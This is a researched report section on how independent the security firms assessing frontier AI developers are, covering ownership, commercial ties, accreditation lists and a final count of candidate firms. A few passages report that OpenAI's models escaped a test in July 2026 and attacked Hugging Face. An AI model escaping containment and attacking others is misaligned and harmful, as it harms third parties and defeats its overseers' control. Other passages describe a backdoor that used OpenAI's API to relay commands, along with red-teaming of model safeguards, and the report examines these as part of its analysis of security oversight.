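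In its footnotes to those three examples, the board cites its meetings with the companies. It had questioned Microsoft for months about what went wrong, while its praise of the competitors apparently relied mostly on their own descriptions. The findings about Microsoft are better supported, because Microsoft confirmed most of the facts. At a U.S. congressional hearing in June 2024, its president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified.

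Google quickly used the report as a sales argument. On 20 May 2024 it launched a Secure Alternative Program, with special prices for organisations that moved to Google Workspace, its email and office service. Dark Reading's *Google Pitches Workspace as Microsoft Email Alternative, Citing CSRB Report* (2024) noted that Google's two blog posts about the offer cited the board's report but never named Microsoft. Nine days later, *Transform Your Agency’s Security Posture with a New Offer from Workspace* (Sinha and Houlihan, 2024) made a similar pitch to government agencies. A Google white paper quoted the board's praise of the company's "comprehensive overhaul".

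Google's offer included a Mandiant incident-response retainer, which a sales page listed beside Workspace. This doesn't show that Mandiant exaggerated anything it told the board, and Google was entitled to quote a public document. But if OpenAI or Microsoft is considering whether to let Mandiant examine its systems, it can expect Google's sales staff to use any criticism that becomes public.

The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, partway through their next investigation. Microsoft had issued its correction only after people with access to its engineers kept asking questions.

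### Microsoft and the attackers who used OpenAI

Three cases involve OpenAI, in which Microsoft holds about a quarter of the shares. In the first, from February 2024, the two companies published coordinated reports on five hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models. Two were linked to China, and one each to Russia, North Korea and Iran. Microsoft knew the groups from its telemetry, while OpenAI could see what they had asked its models. The Russian group had looked up satellite communications and radar imaging, and the North Korean one had drafted text that could be used in phishing emails. OpenAI closed the accounts.

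Both companies played down the danger. OpenAI wrote that its models gave the attackers little that they couldn't get from other tools, and Microsoft wrote that it had seen no significant attacks using the models it monitored closely. These conclusions suited both companies, since OpenAI sold the models and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. They may also have been right, given what models could do at the time. Outsiders couldn't check, because only OpenAI had the complete record of what the attackers had typed.

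Neither report discussed whether any of these groups had tried to break into OpenAI. Three months later Proofpoint, an email-security firm owned by the private equity firm Thoma Bravo, reported that attackers had sent malware to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected with one leading American AI organisation. OpenAI disclosed in October 2024 that a suspected Chinese group had tried to phish its employees. It would be unfair to infer much from Microsoft's silence, since Proofpoint may have seen emails that Microsoft did not.

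The second case became public in January 2025, when Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API the previous autumn. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and Microsoft had warned OpenAI. DeepSeek was suspected of training its own model on answers from OpenAI's model. That would have broken OpenAI's terms, but no model weights would have left the company.

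Microsoft published no report of its own, so the public doesn't know what the evidence was or how sure the researchers were. The private warning was useful to OpenAI and protected Microsoft's investment. Yet Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud catalogue almost exactly when the news came out. The staff who sell models evidently didn't feel bound by the security staff's suspicions or OpenAI's interests. That is mildly reassuring about whether the two sides are independent of each other, but it is weak evidence of what the security staff would publish about OpenAI's own mistakes.

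The third case comes closest to the work of an assessor. In July 2025, while investigating a break-in at a client, Microsoft's incident responders found a backdoor that they named SesameOp. The intruders had been in the client's network for months. The backdoor used OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building AI helpers, as a kind of letterbox:

1. The operators left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account.
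2. The malware fetched a command, decrypted it and ran it on the victim's machine.
3. It then encrypted the result and left it in the same account for the operators to collect.

Anyone watching the victim's network would have seen what looked like ordinary traffic to OpenAI. Microsoft published the technical details and advice on detecting the malware in November 2025, and OpenAI disabled the account and its access key. A state may have targeted the client, since Microsoft thought the purpose was long-term espionage, but it named no government.

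Microsoft wrote that the attackers had misused a feature of the API and had not exploited a vulnerability. That was a fair description, since hackers have long hidden commands in ordinary cloud services, including Microsoft's. But Microsoft did not address whether OpenAI could have noticed the account sooner, which an assessor of OpenAI would have to do. Choosing which question to address is like choosing whether to call a weakness a configuration error or an unsafe default.

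None of these cases required Microsoft to say anything that would seriously damage OpenAI. To their credit, its analysts did publish an awkward fact about a partner's product, with enough detail for others to act on it. But disclosing that a government could take the partner's most valuable asset would be much more damaging.

Microsoft's role has since grown. Under an April 2026 arrangement, it committed its entire cybersecurity team to protecting OpenAI's models and infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models*. In return, OpenAI gave Microsoft its most capable models for security work. If Microsoft assessed OpenAI now, it would be assessing its own staff's work, even on systems unconnected to Azure.

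### Google's analysts when Google was affected

Google's analysts faced a small test of the same kind in 2025. In June the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which includes Mandiant's former report writers, published a warning about a group it called UNC6040, whose members phoned companies' employees and talked them into giving access to Salesforce, a service where businesses keep customer records. That month, similar calls succeeded at Google, and the intruders copied data from one of its Salesforce databases.

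Google added this admission to its analysts' original warning on 5 August. It was embarrassing, because the company had fallen for a trick its own experts had just described, and Google could have left the report as it was. But about two months had passed by then, though Google may have needed some of that time to find out what was missing. Google was also the only source for the claim that the data were mostly basic and public business details.

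A much larger case began that month, involving Drift, a sales chatbot made by Salesloft that many companies connect to their Salesforce and email accounts. Intruders stole the tokens that make these connections work and used them from 8 August to copy data from companies' Salesforce databases. Google's analysts later said more than 700 organisations might have been affected.

On 26 August, the Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant described the theft as confined to the Salesforce connection. Two days later they corrected this, reporting that the intruders had also read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. They advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift as stolen. Google switched off the connection between Workspace and Drift and stressed that neither Workspace nor Alphabet had suffered a breach.

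Salesloft had meanwhile hired Mandiant to find the cause. Mandiant traced the breach to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the intruders had been active from March to June, and then to Drift's systems in Amazon's cloud, where they took the tokens. Mandiant was therefore investigating for Salesloft while Mandiant's owner, Google, supplied one of the affected products.

Google made its correction within two days, much faster than Microsoft, which took six months. But Google's conflict of interest was weak, because the fault lay with Salesloft and an honest report did Google almost no harm. Any serious distortion would also probably have come out within days, because Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and other victims had their own logs and published their own accounts. Few outsiders would have similar evidence for checking an assessment of an AI developer's defences.

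Neither case shows what Mandiant would do if it traced a theft of Anthropic's weights to a fault in Google's data centres. There is no public example of Mandiant blaming Google for a serious breach at a client, and no way to tell whether that is because it has never found Google at fault for one.

### Project Zero's deadlines

Google has a longer record of judging competitors through Project Zero, a team it set up in 2014 to look for unknown flaws in widely used software. When the team finds a flaw, it tells the maker and normally allows 90 days for a fix, which it can extend by 14 days if the fix is nearly ready. If the maker misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details. It applies the same rules to Google's own products.

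In an early case, in January 2015, Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. A Microsoft manager complained that the decision felt less like a principle than a "gotcha". Google responded the following month by introducing the 14-day extension for all vendors.

Project Zero published its results by vendor in February 2022. The figures cover flaws reported from 2019 to 2021.

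| Vendor | Flaws reported | Average days to fix | Fixed within 90 days | Missed deadline and extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25 | 25 | 96% | 4% |
| Google | 56 | 44 | 95% | 2% |
| Mozilla | 10 | 46 | 90% | 0% |
| Adobe | 19 | 65 | 79% | 0% |
| Apple | 84 | 69 | 87% | 5% |
| Samsung | 10 | 72 | 80% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 80 | 83 | 76% | 5% |
| Oracle | 7 | 109 | 43% | 57% |

Google took about half as long as Microsoft to fix flaws. Favouritism could explain the gap, but so could more ordinary differences. Microsoft releases most fixes once a month, and an operating system takes longer to change than a browser. Google's engineers may also find it easier than Microsoft's to get help from Project Zero, whose staff are their colleagues. That would be an advantage of common ownership even if Project Zero applied the same rules to both companies.

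Some of the more detailed figures are unfavourable to Google. Fixes for its Pixel phones took 78 days on average, against 70 for Apple's iPhones, although the Pixel average covers only six flaws. In November 2022 the team also criticised phone makers for failing to pass on fixes that a graphics chip's designer had already made, and named Pixel among the phones still exposed.

This is the best evidence that a team owned by a competitor can treat its owner and its owner's rivals alike. The equal treatment is mostly due to the rule, since a fixed deadline leaves little to argue about and other researchers can reproduce a software flaw from the published details. The one large choice left to the team is which products to examine, and it reported more flaws in Apple's and Microsoft's products than in Google's. That may reflect how many people use each product or where the team expected to find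 flaws, but the table doesn't show the reason.

An assessor of model weights has no such rule to follow, and outsiders can't repeat its work. Google can fairly cite Project Zero as proof that it tolerates criticism from its own staff, but the figures are not evidence that a confidential judgement by Mandiant can be trusted.

### Victims that commercial reports leave out

The cases so far concern what firms said about incidents they chose to discuss, out of a much larger number. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) examines which victims appear in security firms' public reports and compares these with reports from independent research centres. According to the abstract, firms follow only some threats and "only report publicly on a subset of the subset".

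Slashdot's *Most Cyber-Security Reports Only Focus On the Cool Threats* describes a study of 700 reports from 2009 to 2019. Commercial firms wrote 629 of them. Only 82 of those (13%) mentioned threats to civil society, such as campaign groups and dissidents, and 22 (3.5%) made such a threat their main subject, according to iGuRu (2020). By contrast, most of the independent centres' reports dealt mainly with civil society.

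The proposed explanation is that campaign groups can't afford expensive protection, so firms see fewer of the attacks on them and gain little by publishing the ones they do see. A report on spies inside a bank or a defence company also advertises the firm to other banks and defence companies. Some of the neglected victims are in democracies. In earlier work from the same project, for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Eliminating a Blind Spot*, Maschmeyer found that the United States had the second-largest share of reported threats to civil society, after China.

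The comparison is limited because independent centres exist largely to study threats to civil society, so their reports can't show the true proportion of such attacks. Deibert also directs the Citizen Lab, one of the best known of these centres. The 13% is a sound measure of what firms publish, but how far it differs from the true proportion remains uncertain.

The study found that threat-intelligence firms publish only part of what they know, and that they choose which part partly for business reasons. This matters more for AI developers than the firms' neglect of victims who cannot pay, because AI developers are rich and famous. A developer can pay a firm to investigate an attack and to keep quiet about it. The study did not examine ownership, and nobody seems to have measured whether firms write less about attacks on companies their owners have invested in.

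Such a study would be difficult, because a firm that stays silent may have nothing to report. In 2020, Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading paid threat-intelligence services and found almost no overlap between the technical traces they supplied to customers. Even for 22 hacking groups that both services tracked, only about 2.5% to 4% of the traces matched on average. If two experienced firms see such different things, the lack of a Microsoft report on an intrusion at OpenAI would be very weak evidence for either a cover-up or the absence of an intrusion.

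### Known security work at AI developers

Developers hire outside security firms but seldom name them. The clearest example of a named firm is SpecterOps, an American company known for simulated attacks. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced that SpecterOps was continuously testing OpenAI's defences across its corporate, cloud and production systems. Almost nothing else on the public record bears as closely on weight theft. OpenAI published no results and did not say whether the testers were allowed to target the weights.

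At the time, the two companies were also producing training material to improve the security skills of OpenAI's models, according to the same announcement. In April 2026 SpecterOps joined the first group of organisations in Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme through which OpenAI gives selected defenders its more powerful models for security work. SpecterOps (2026) said it was selected partly because of its experience with clients, "including OpenAI itself". Two months later it was also a partner in Daybreak, a related OpenAI programme, and planned to bring OpenAI's models to its own customers.

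SpecterOps has no known ownership or equity tie to a developer, but it has a commercial tie to OpenAI, the developer it tests. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would rule out "other significant commercial business", but neither company has published the terms that would show whether these programmes fit that description. Almost any expert firm would want access to such models, but the tie could still make SpecterOps reluctant to deliver a verdict that OpenAI disliked, or to repeat it in public.

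CrowdStrike is in a similar position. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike and other advisers to check its understanding of what the models had done (OpenAI, 2026). CrowdStrike's *Frontier AI for Defenders* notes that the firm's main product, Falcon, already uses OpenAI's models. CrowdStrike was therefore examining the behavior of a supplier's models inside that supplier's network. It has also worked with Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

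The published findings came from OpenAI, which released its own account on 26 August, and from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which released a 91-page analysis of the models' behaviour. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That week included many of the key events, and METR praised OpenAI for supplying about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI still set the limits of the independent analysis. Readers learned only as much of CrowdStrike's view as OpenAI's report included.

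Other known engagements answer narrower questions:

- In May 2026 malicious code in a widely shared software package reached two OpenAI employees' devices. Daily Security Review's *OpenAI Confirms Breach via Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* reported that an outside incident-response firm found the damage limited to those devices and some credentials and certificates. Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack* also mentioned outside specialists. Neither account names them.
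- ControlPlane's *OpenAI* describes attempts by that firm to make GPT-4o, o3-mini and two AI agents misbehave. OpenAI has hired further red-team organisations, which it did not name, to try to get past its safeguards. The firm Irregular has tested how well OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can hack.
- US and British government teams have searched OpenAI's products for security flaws, and OpenAI has published examples of the repairs that followed.
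- The British security firm NCC Group reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, which processes users' data in the cloud, and published the weaknesses it found in November 2025.
- Without any invitation, Wiz found an open database at DeepSeek in January 2025 that exposed users' chats and secret keys. It had earlier found 38 terabytes of private data that Microsoft's AI researchers had left exposed.

NCC Group's review shows that a developer can let an outside firm publish criticism of its systems, at least when the subject is users' privacy. Wiz published because it needed nobody's permission, but it could report only what was visible from the internet. A judgement about model weights needs access that only the developer or its cloud partner can give.

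Most of the known engagements are at OpenAI. This probably reflects OpenAI's openness about testing more than the amount it buys, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI presumably also hire outside testers. None of the firms OpenAI has named as testing its network or investigating an incident there belongs to Google, Microsoft or Amazon. The developers may have been avoiding such firms, or may have hired them under contracts that forbid either side from disclosing it.

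## Counting the independent incident-response firms with state-actor experience

Between three and eleven firms have investigated state actors and have no known ownership, equity or large commercial tie to a frontier AI developer. The count depends mostly on the definitions of three terms.

"State-actor experience" could mean that a firm has passed a government's test, published an investigation of state hackers, or investigated them confidentially. Outsiders can check only the first two. "Independent" could exclude only firms that an AI company owns, or also those that do significant business with one. "Firm" is ambiguous because many incident responders work inside larger companies. Unit 42, for example, is the threat-intelligence and incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls and other security products. Such a team counts here as part of its parent because the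 parent's contracts could influence its work. Firms that have merged count as one.

### What the official lists test

Several governments test incident responders and publish the names of those that pass. The tests mostly cover advanced persistent threats (APTs), roughly intruders skilled and patient enough to stay hidden in a network for months. Many of these intruders work for states, but the term also covers some criminals.

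Germany's federal office for information security, the BSI, has the most accessible list. To qualify, a firm must submit written evidence of its services and then show government experts how it would handle a fictional attack, according to BSI's *Qualified service providers*. BSI's *Qualifizierte APT-Response Dienstleister* (2020) lists 12 firms that had passed by March 2020. At least ten more have joined since. CrowdStrike (2022), Northwave, Airbus Protect (2023), CANCOM (2025), Controlware (2026), Cisco Talos, NVISO and SECUINFRA announced their own listings. The trade site B2B Cyber Security reported Trend Micro's listing and, in *BSI ranks Sophos as a Qualified APT Response Provider*, Sophos's. That makes at least 22 firms, unless some have left.

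A fictional scenario tests whether a firm knows what to do, not whether it has done it. The 2020 list is also a poor guide to ownership. Its comparison table shows all 12 firms as having headquarters in the European Union, including FireEye, which then owned Mandiant and was based in California.

Britain's test is stricter. To reach the Enhanced Level of the incident-response scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a firm must be able to track APTs, respond to their intrusions and attribute the attacks by a sound method. It must also produce reports from its own data with enough detail for other responders to detect similar attacks. NCSC's *Assured Cyber Incident Response Scheme Enhanced Level Scheme Standard* (2024) sets these conditions and defines an APT as an intruder who hides in a network to steal confidential information over an extended period. The definition does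 not mention governments, but it fits a theft of model weights quite well.

The scheme also has a Standard Level for common, often financially motivated attacks (CREST, *NCSC Cyber Incident Response Scheme*). The Enhanced and Standard Levels were called Level 1 and Level 2 until December 2024, when Catherine H announced the change for the NCSC in *Assured Cyber Incident Response scheme*. NCC Group held Level 1 (NCC Group, 2023), and the NCSC added Unit 42 to the Enhanced Level in September 2025, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Raising the Bar for Incident Response* (2025). CrowdStrike has announced that it meets the "NCSC CIR Standard" without specifying the level.

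These tests can classify the same firm very differently. Sophos qualified in Germany as an APT responder, but Harrison's *Sophos Incident Response achieves NCSC Certified Incident Response (CIR) Level 2 status* announces the British status for financially motivated crime. A buyer who relied on the British status alone would underrate Sophos, which has published extensive research on Chinese state hackers.

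In France, incident-response firms seeking PRIS qualification must meet 213 requirements and complete a trial job in real conditions, according to the certification body LSTI in *What is PRIS qualification?*. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, sets out the current requirements in *Prestataires de réponse aux incidents de sécurité* (2025). It updates its catalogue of qualified services at least once a month, so any count quoted elsewhere soon goes out of date.

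The US National Security Agency (NSA) began accrediting incident responders in 2014 after reviewing them in 21 areas (Defense One, *NSA accredits Lockheed Martin to help respond to cyberattacks*, 2014). The review covered past performance, staff qualifications and the handling of clients' data, among other things (NSA, *National Security Cyber Assistance Program (NSCAP)*). The first seven firms accredited were Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen Hamilton, CrowdStrike, FireEye, Mandiant, Maddrix and Verizon (ExecutiveBiz, *NSA Accredits 7 Companies for Cyber Incident Response Services*). By June 2019 the NSA listed 16 accredited firms and warned that accreditation was not an endorsement (*NSCAP Accredited Companies*, 2019). In a later notice, the NSA put the programme on a "temporary hold" and closed it to new applicants.

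| Country | Entry test | Latest date | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Written evidence, then an interview about a fictional attack | April 2026, when Controlware joined | 12 in 2020, at least 10 added since |
| UK, Enhanced Level | Ability to track, attribute and handle APTs, shown by the firm's own reports | Standard of December 2024 | NCC Group and Unit 42 among them |
| France | 213 requirements and a trial job | Requirements of October 2025 | Changes monthly |
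| US | Review of 21 areas | June 2019, now on hold | 16 |

Some of the British conditions favour big companies. An Enhanced Level firm has to answer emergency calls within an hour, send people anywhere in the world within a working day and install its monitoring software on about 5,000 devices in one job. A planned assessment needs none of this emergency capacity. Big companies are also the most likely to have large contracts with AI developers and cloud companies, so a buyer who chooses only from the official lists may rule out small firms that can do the work and have fewer such ties.

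None of the 28 numbered conditions in the British standard concerns who owns the firm. One forbids responders from insisting on their own tools if the client's are good enough, which gives the client some protection against a firm that also sells security products.

### How mergers shrank the pool

The German, British and American lists and announcements, together with an article on the first British firms, contain 41 different names. Several of these firms have since merged, leaving 38 companies. The count excludes firms that hold only the French qualification, such as the consultancy Wavestone.

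Ownership has changed most among the early British firms. Rowe's *IT security companies certified* named the first five as Detica, Context, Mandiant, MWR and Dell SecureWorks. Detica was already part of the defence company BAE Systems and still is. Context went to Accenture, Mandiant to Google, MWR to the Finnish company F-Secure and SecureWorks to Sophos. A client seeking a second opinion on Mandiant's work then had four alternatives, one of which now belongs to a company with a billion-dollar commitment to Anthropic's evaluations.

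| Deal | Terms and date | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Context to Accenture | Completed in March 2020 | Led to a tie to Anthropic years later |
| Symantec's incident responders to Accenture | Completed in April 2020 | The same |
| Crypsis to Palo Alto Networks | $265 million, September 2020 | Gave Unit 42 its incident-response business |
| Recorded Future to Mastercard | $2.65 billion, December 2024 | Changed the owner of a threat-intelligence supplier |
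| Secureworks to Sophos | $859 million, February 2025 | One firm fewer, and one tie fewer |
| Stroz Friedberg to LevelBlue | Agreed in May 2025 | One firm fewer |
| CyberCX to Accenture | Agreed in August 2025 | One firm fewer, and a tie to Anthropic |

Google's purchase of Mandiant is the clearest example of a deal that tied investigators to an AI developer. The firms Accenture bought became tied to one only later. Accenture bought Context and Symantec's incident responders before Anthropic existed, and CyberCX, an Australian group with about 1,400 staff, agreed to join Accenture a year before Accenture and Anthropic announced their evaluation partnership.

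The other deals mainly left fewer firms to choose from. LevelBlue, which AT&T set up with the investment firm WillJam Ventures, bought Stroz Friedberg from the insurance broker Aon. In the same year it bought Trustwave, another security firm with its own responders. Mastercard's purchase of Recorded Future did not change the number of incident-response firms, because Recorded Future mainly sells threat intelligence.

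The sale of Secureworks to Sophos arguably made Secureworks more independent. Its previous majority owner, Dell Technologies, sells AI servers to xAI, while Sophos belongs to the private equity firm Thoma Bravo, which has no known stake in a frontier developer. Booz Allen Hamilton's purchase of Morphick in 2017 also removed one firm from the pool but created no known tie to a frontier developer. The NSA still listed Morphick separately two years later.

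### Who owns whom

Of the 38 firms, only Mandiant belongs to an AI developer or its cloud partner. Microsoft's and Amazon's teams are not on the list. Excluding firms by ownership alone therefore leaves 37, which makes the problem look much smaller than it is, because Mandiant does a large share of the world's work on state hackers.

Excluding firms whose owners hold shares in frontier AI developers removes Cisco Talos, which belongs to the networking-equipment maker Cisco, and leaves 36 firms. Cisco's investment arm took part in Anthropic's funding round of March 2025 and xAI's of January 2026. Its stakes are far smaller than Google's or Amazon's, so an argument based on how much the owner could lose would be much weaker here. A buyer who sets a minimum stake for exclusion, such as the 10% in the EU's rule for rating agencies, could put Cisco Talos back on the list.

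CrowdStrike is harder to classify. CapitalG, one of Alphabet's investment funds, owned about 11% of the company when it went public in 2019. Alphabet would report any CrowdStrike shares it still holds in its quarterly Form 13F, which does not cover its Anthropic stake. CrowdStrike stays in the count at this stage, but this does not affect the result because it has other ties.

A security firm and a developer can also be linked through a shared investor, without any direct dealings between them. Sygnia, an Israeli firm known for investigating Chinese state hackers, belongs to Temasek, Singapore's state investment company. Temasek took part in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round. Sygnia is not among the 41 names, but it would fail the equity screen if added.

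### What counts as a large commercial tie

Nearly every security company buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so a screen that removed all customers would remove almost everyone. The count treats a commercial tie as large if the security firm or its parent has:

- a commitment of at least $1 billion with a frontier developer or its cloud partner
- a company-wide partnership to resell or use a developer's models
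- access to a powerful model that the developer keeps from the general public

Seven of the remaining 36 firms meet at least one of these conditions. Accenture has its evaluation partnership with Anthropic. PwC became the first company to resell ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, and Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would make Claude available to more than 470,000 staff. KPMG committed $2 billion to Microsoft's cloud and AI services in 2023. Deutsche Telekom, the parent of Telekom Security, announced a partnership with OpenAI in December 2025. The other two are CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which are the most important to classify correctly because they have much more experience with state hackers than most of the firms that pass.

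#### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike attributed the 2016 intrusion at the US Democratic National Committee to two Russian groups, and US intelligence agencies later confirmed that the Russian state was responsible. CrowdStrike has investigated many state actors since. Its main product, Falcon, records activity on customers' computers, so its analysts have data from many companies as well as from their own cases.

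CrowdStrike runs its Falcon software largely in Amazon's cloud and sells much of its software through Amazon's online marketplace. It also has a close arrangement with Google, whose subsidiary Mandiant has used Falcon in its investigations since 2024. If a developer hired CrowdStrike to check Mandiant's findings, Mandiant might have gathered the underlying data with Falcon. A second firm's opinion would still be useful, but a blind spot in Falcon would affect both firms.

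CrowdStrike's ties to AI developers are more recent. It was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The project gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similarly capable models. Anthropic held the model back from general release because it was so good at finding such flaws. CrowdStrike's Falcon platform also uses OpenAI's models, and OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike after OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July. CrowdStrike therefore depends on the two leading developers for technology, and at least one of them is also a client.

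#### Palo Alto Networks and Unit 42

Unit 42 began as a research team and added incident response through the purchase of Crypsis. In 2025 it reported that a Chinese espionage group it called Phantom Taurus had spied on foreign ministries, embassies and telecommunications companies. Palo Alto Networks' *NCSC CIR Enhanced Level Assured Service Provider* repeats the NCSC's advice that likely targets of state-backed attackers should choose an Enhanced Level firm. That advice fits a frontier AI developer.

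Unit 42's parent, Palo Alto Networks, has the largest known cloud contract of any firm in the pool. In December 2025 it agreed to pay Google Cloud what Reuters reported was nearly $10 billion over several years. It also uses Gemini in its products and sells them through Google's marketplace. Google, which owns Mandiant, is thus one of Palo Alto Networks' most important suppliers, which is a reason for caution if Unit 42 assesses Google DeepMind or any developer that keeps its weights in Google's data centres.

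Leaving the contract would be slow and expensive, so Google would not necessarily lose the business if Unit 42 criticised it, and Palo Alto Networks could not easily threaten to go elsewhere. A large customer can also be blunt with a supplier. The contract doesn't show which side has more bargaining power, but managers at Palo Alto Networks have a clear interest in staying on good terms with Google.

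Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike have both had access to security models that OpenAI restricts to approved defenders. Palo Alto Networks was also a launch partner of Project Glasswing, as were Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic extended access to more than 40 further organisations and offered up to $100 million in credits to cover their use of the model. A buyer should ask every candidate, including those that pass this screen, whether it was one of these organisations.

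### How access to a model can bind a firm

Access to a restricted model can be more valuable to a security company than a small shareholding in the developer. A company with access can find flaws in its own products sooner, offer customers a service that others cannot match, and learn what attackers will be able to do once similar models are widely available. The developer decides who gets access and can usually end it far more easily than it could take back shares.

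Suppose access to such a model earns a security company $100 million a year, and a damning report about the developer creates a one-in-ten chance of losing access for a year. The expected loss is $10 million, twice the $5 million fee in the earlier example. The developer can put this pressure on the assessor without making a threat, just by choosing members for the next trial while the assessor's managers are deciding how to word the report.

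Share stakes in listed companies can be traced through public filings, but access to a developer's model often can't. Firms readily announce that a developer has chosen them but seldom that it has dropped them. If an assessor lost access after an unfavourable report, readers of its assessment would therefore struggle to find out, or to learn that other firms had concluded that criticism could end their access too.

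The pressure is probably weaker than the example suggests. Developers need security companies to repair the flaws that their models find, and a developer that expelled CrowdStrike after a critical report would appear to be punishing honesty. A security company with access to several developers' models can replace one with another, although the replacement might not be as good. Access is also less of a favour and more like an ordinary supply contract when dozens of competitors have the same model.

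The tie is weakest when the developer gives access under published conditions that it can't change for one member alone. For an assessor, the contract could guarantee access for a fixed period whatever the assessor concludes. Without a guarantee of this kind, this report's third grade of tie can be as serious as its second, because a firm whose revenue depends on a developer's permission has more to lose than one whose parent holds a fraction of a percent of the developer's shares.

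### Which firms have published a state-actor case

The commercial screen leaves 29 firms. Many are competent German responders or American consultancies whose work on state hackers, if any, is confidential. The last screen keeps only firms that have published an investigation or analysis of a state actor that outsiders can criticise.

This step removes nineteen firms: Airbus Protect, Alvarez & Marsal, BFK, Booz Allen Hamilton, CANCOM, Controlware, Corporate Trust, DXC, ERNW Research, Grant Thornton's German firm, HiSolutions, Lockheed Martin, Maddrix, Northrop Grumman, Northwave, QuoSec, SySS, Sylint and Verizon. It is the least certain step, because a single overlooked report would put a firm back in the count, and some of these firms may have excellent investigators whose clients never let them publish.

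Lockheed Martin is a borderline case. In 2011 its analysts published a well-known paper on the stages of a patient intruder's attack, using three attempts against Lockheed as the example. They described a state-like attacker without naming a state, and they were defending their own company. They were clearly experienced, but a buyer can learn little from the paper about how Lockheed's current staff would assess another company.

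Ten firms pass. Five of them have published a case since 2022 that drew on systems an attacker had actually entered:

- NCC Group, a British firm, and its Dutch subsidiary Fox-IT described in 2025 how North Korean hackers had used three remote-control programs against a cryptocurrency company.
- NVISO, a Belgian firm, analysed Windows versions of Brickstorm, a backdoor that Chinese spies had used against European companies, in 2025.
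- Sophos published an account in 2024 of Chinese groups that had attacked its firewalls for more than five years.
- Trend Micro, a Japanese firm, reported in 2024 on a Chinese group that had broken into telecommunications companies and government bodies in many countries.
- WithSecure, which F-Secure split off in 2022, traced a theft of research data to North Korea in 2023, partly because the intruders had once connected from a North Korean internet address.

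The evidence for the other five is older or less direct. BAE Systems, with PwC, exposed a Chinese campaign in 2017 that reached companies through their IT suppliers. NetWitness inherited the responders of the security company RSA, who published a report on a suspected Chinese group in 2014. G DATA analysed the Russian spying program Uroburos the same year. DCSO and SECUINFRA have published analyses of malware linked to North Korea and to a suspected South Asian espionage group. Analysing malware doesn't require following an intruder through a client's network.

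#### Volexity

Volexity, a small American firm, is missing from the pool but has a better record than several firms in it. It specialises in memory forensics, which means examining a copy of a computer's working memory for traces that never reach the disk. It has no known tie to an AI developer or cloud partner.

Volexity removed the SolarWinds intruders from an American think tank's network before most of the world knew about them, and they came back twice. In one of these intrusions, they stole a secret key that let them bypass two-factor authentication for email. An assessor who has seen an attacker return like this is likely to ask a developer what it would do after a first, apparently successful clean-up.

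In another case, Russian hackers had a victim's password but could not log in over the internet, which required a second form of identification. The victim's Wi-Fi needed only the password, so the hackers broke into the network of an organisation across the street, found a computer within range of the Wi-Fi, and connected from there. Volexity investigated the attack in 2022 and published its findings in 2024. The case gives an AI developer's assessor good reason to examine neighbouring organisations as well as the developer's own building.

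Volexity also discovered in April 2024 that a probable state actor was using a previously unknown flaw in Palo Alto Networks' firewalls. Palo Alto Networks credited Volexity with the discovery and issued a fix. The case illustrates why a developer that uses these firewalls might want somebody other than Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 to examine them, though it doesn't mean that Unit 42 would have hidden the flaw.

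### The count

| Step | Firms removed or added | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Names on the German, British and American lists | | 41 |
| Merged firms counted once | Secureworks under Sophos, Morphick under Booz Allen Hamilton, Context and Symantec's responders under Accenture | 38 |
| Owned by an AI developer or cloud partner | Mandiant | 37 |
| Equity tie | Cisco Talos | 36 |
| Large commercial tie | Accenture, CrowdStrike, Deloitte, KPMG, Palo Alto Networks, PwC, Telekom Security | 29 |
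| No known published state-actor case | The 19 firms named above | 10 |
| Only older cases or malware analysis | BAE Systems, DCSO, G DATA, NetWitness, SECUINFRA | 5 |
| Not on the lists, but with recent cases | Volexity added | 6 |

Six is a reasonable central figure. The next table shows what happens to it when a buyer is stricter or more relaxed.

| Definition | Firms | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest: recent cases, no large commercial tie, and no major security products of its own that run on a rented cloud | NCC Group, NVISO, Volexity | 3 |
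| Central: recent cases and no large commercial tie | Those three, Sophos, Trend Micro, WithSecure | 6 |
| Commercial ties allowed, recent cases required | Those six, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, PwC | 9 |
| Older cases and malware analysis allowed, no large commercial tie | The central six, BAE Systems, DCSO, G DATA, NetWitness, SECUINFRA | 11 |

The strictest definition excludes Sophos, Trend Micro and WithSecure because they depend on cloud companies to deliver their products. They may also end up assessing a network that one of those products protects. Both objections seem minor if the developer uses neither their products nor the same cloud company.

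Some firms that meet even the strictest definition of independence still have ties to AI developers. NCC Group has done at least one paid review of a Google product, Private AI Compute. NVISO uses other companies' tools, including Microsoft's, in its monitoring services. A buyer who excluded both firms would be left with Volexity, and a single small firm could not assess every frontier developer before a common deadline.

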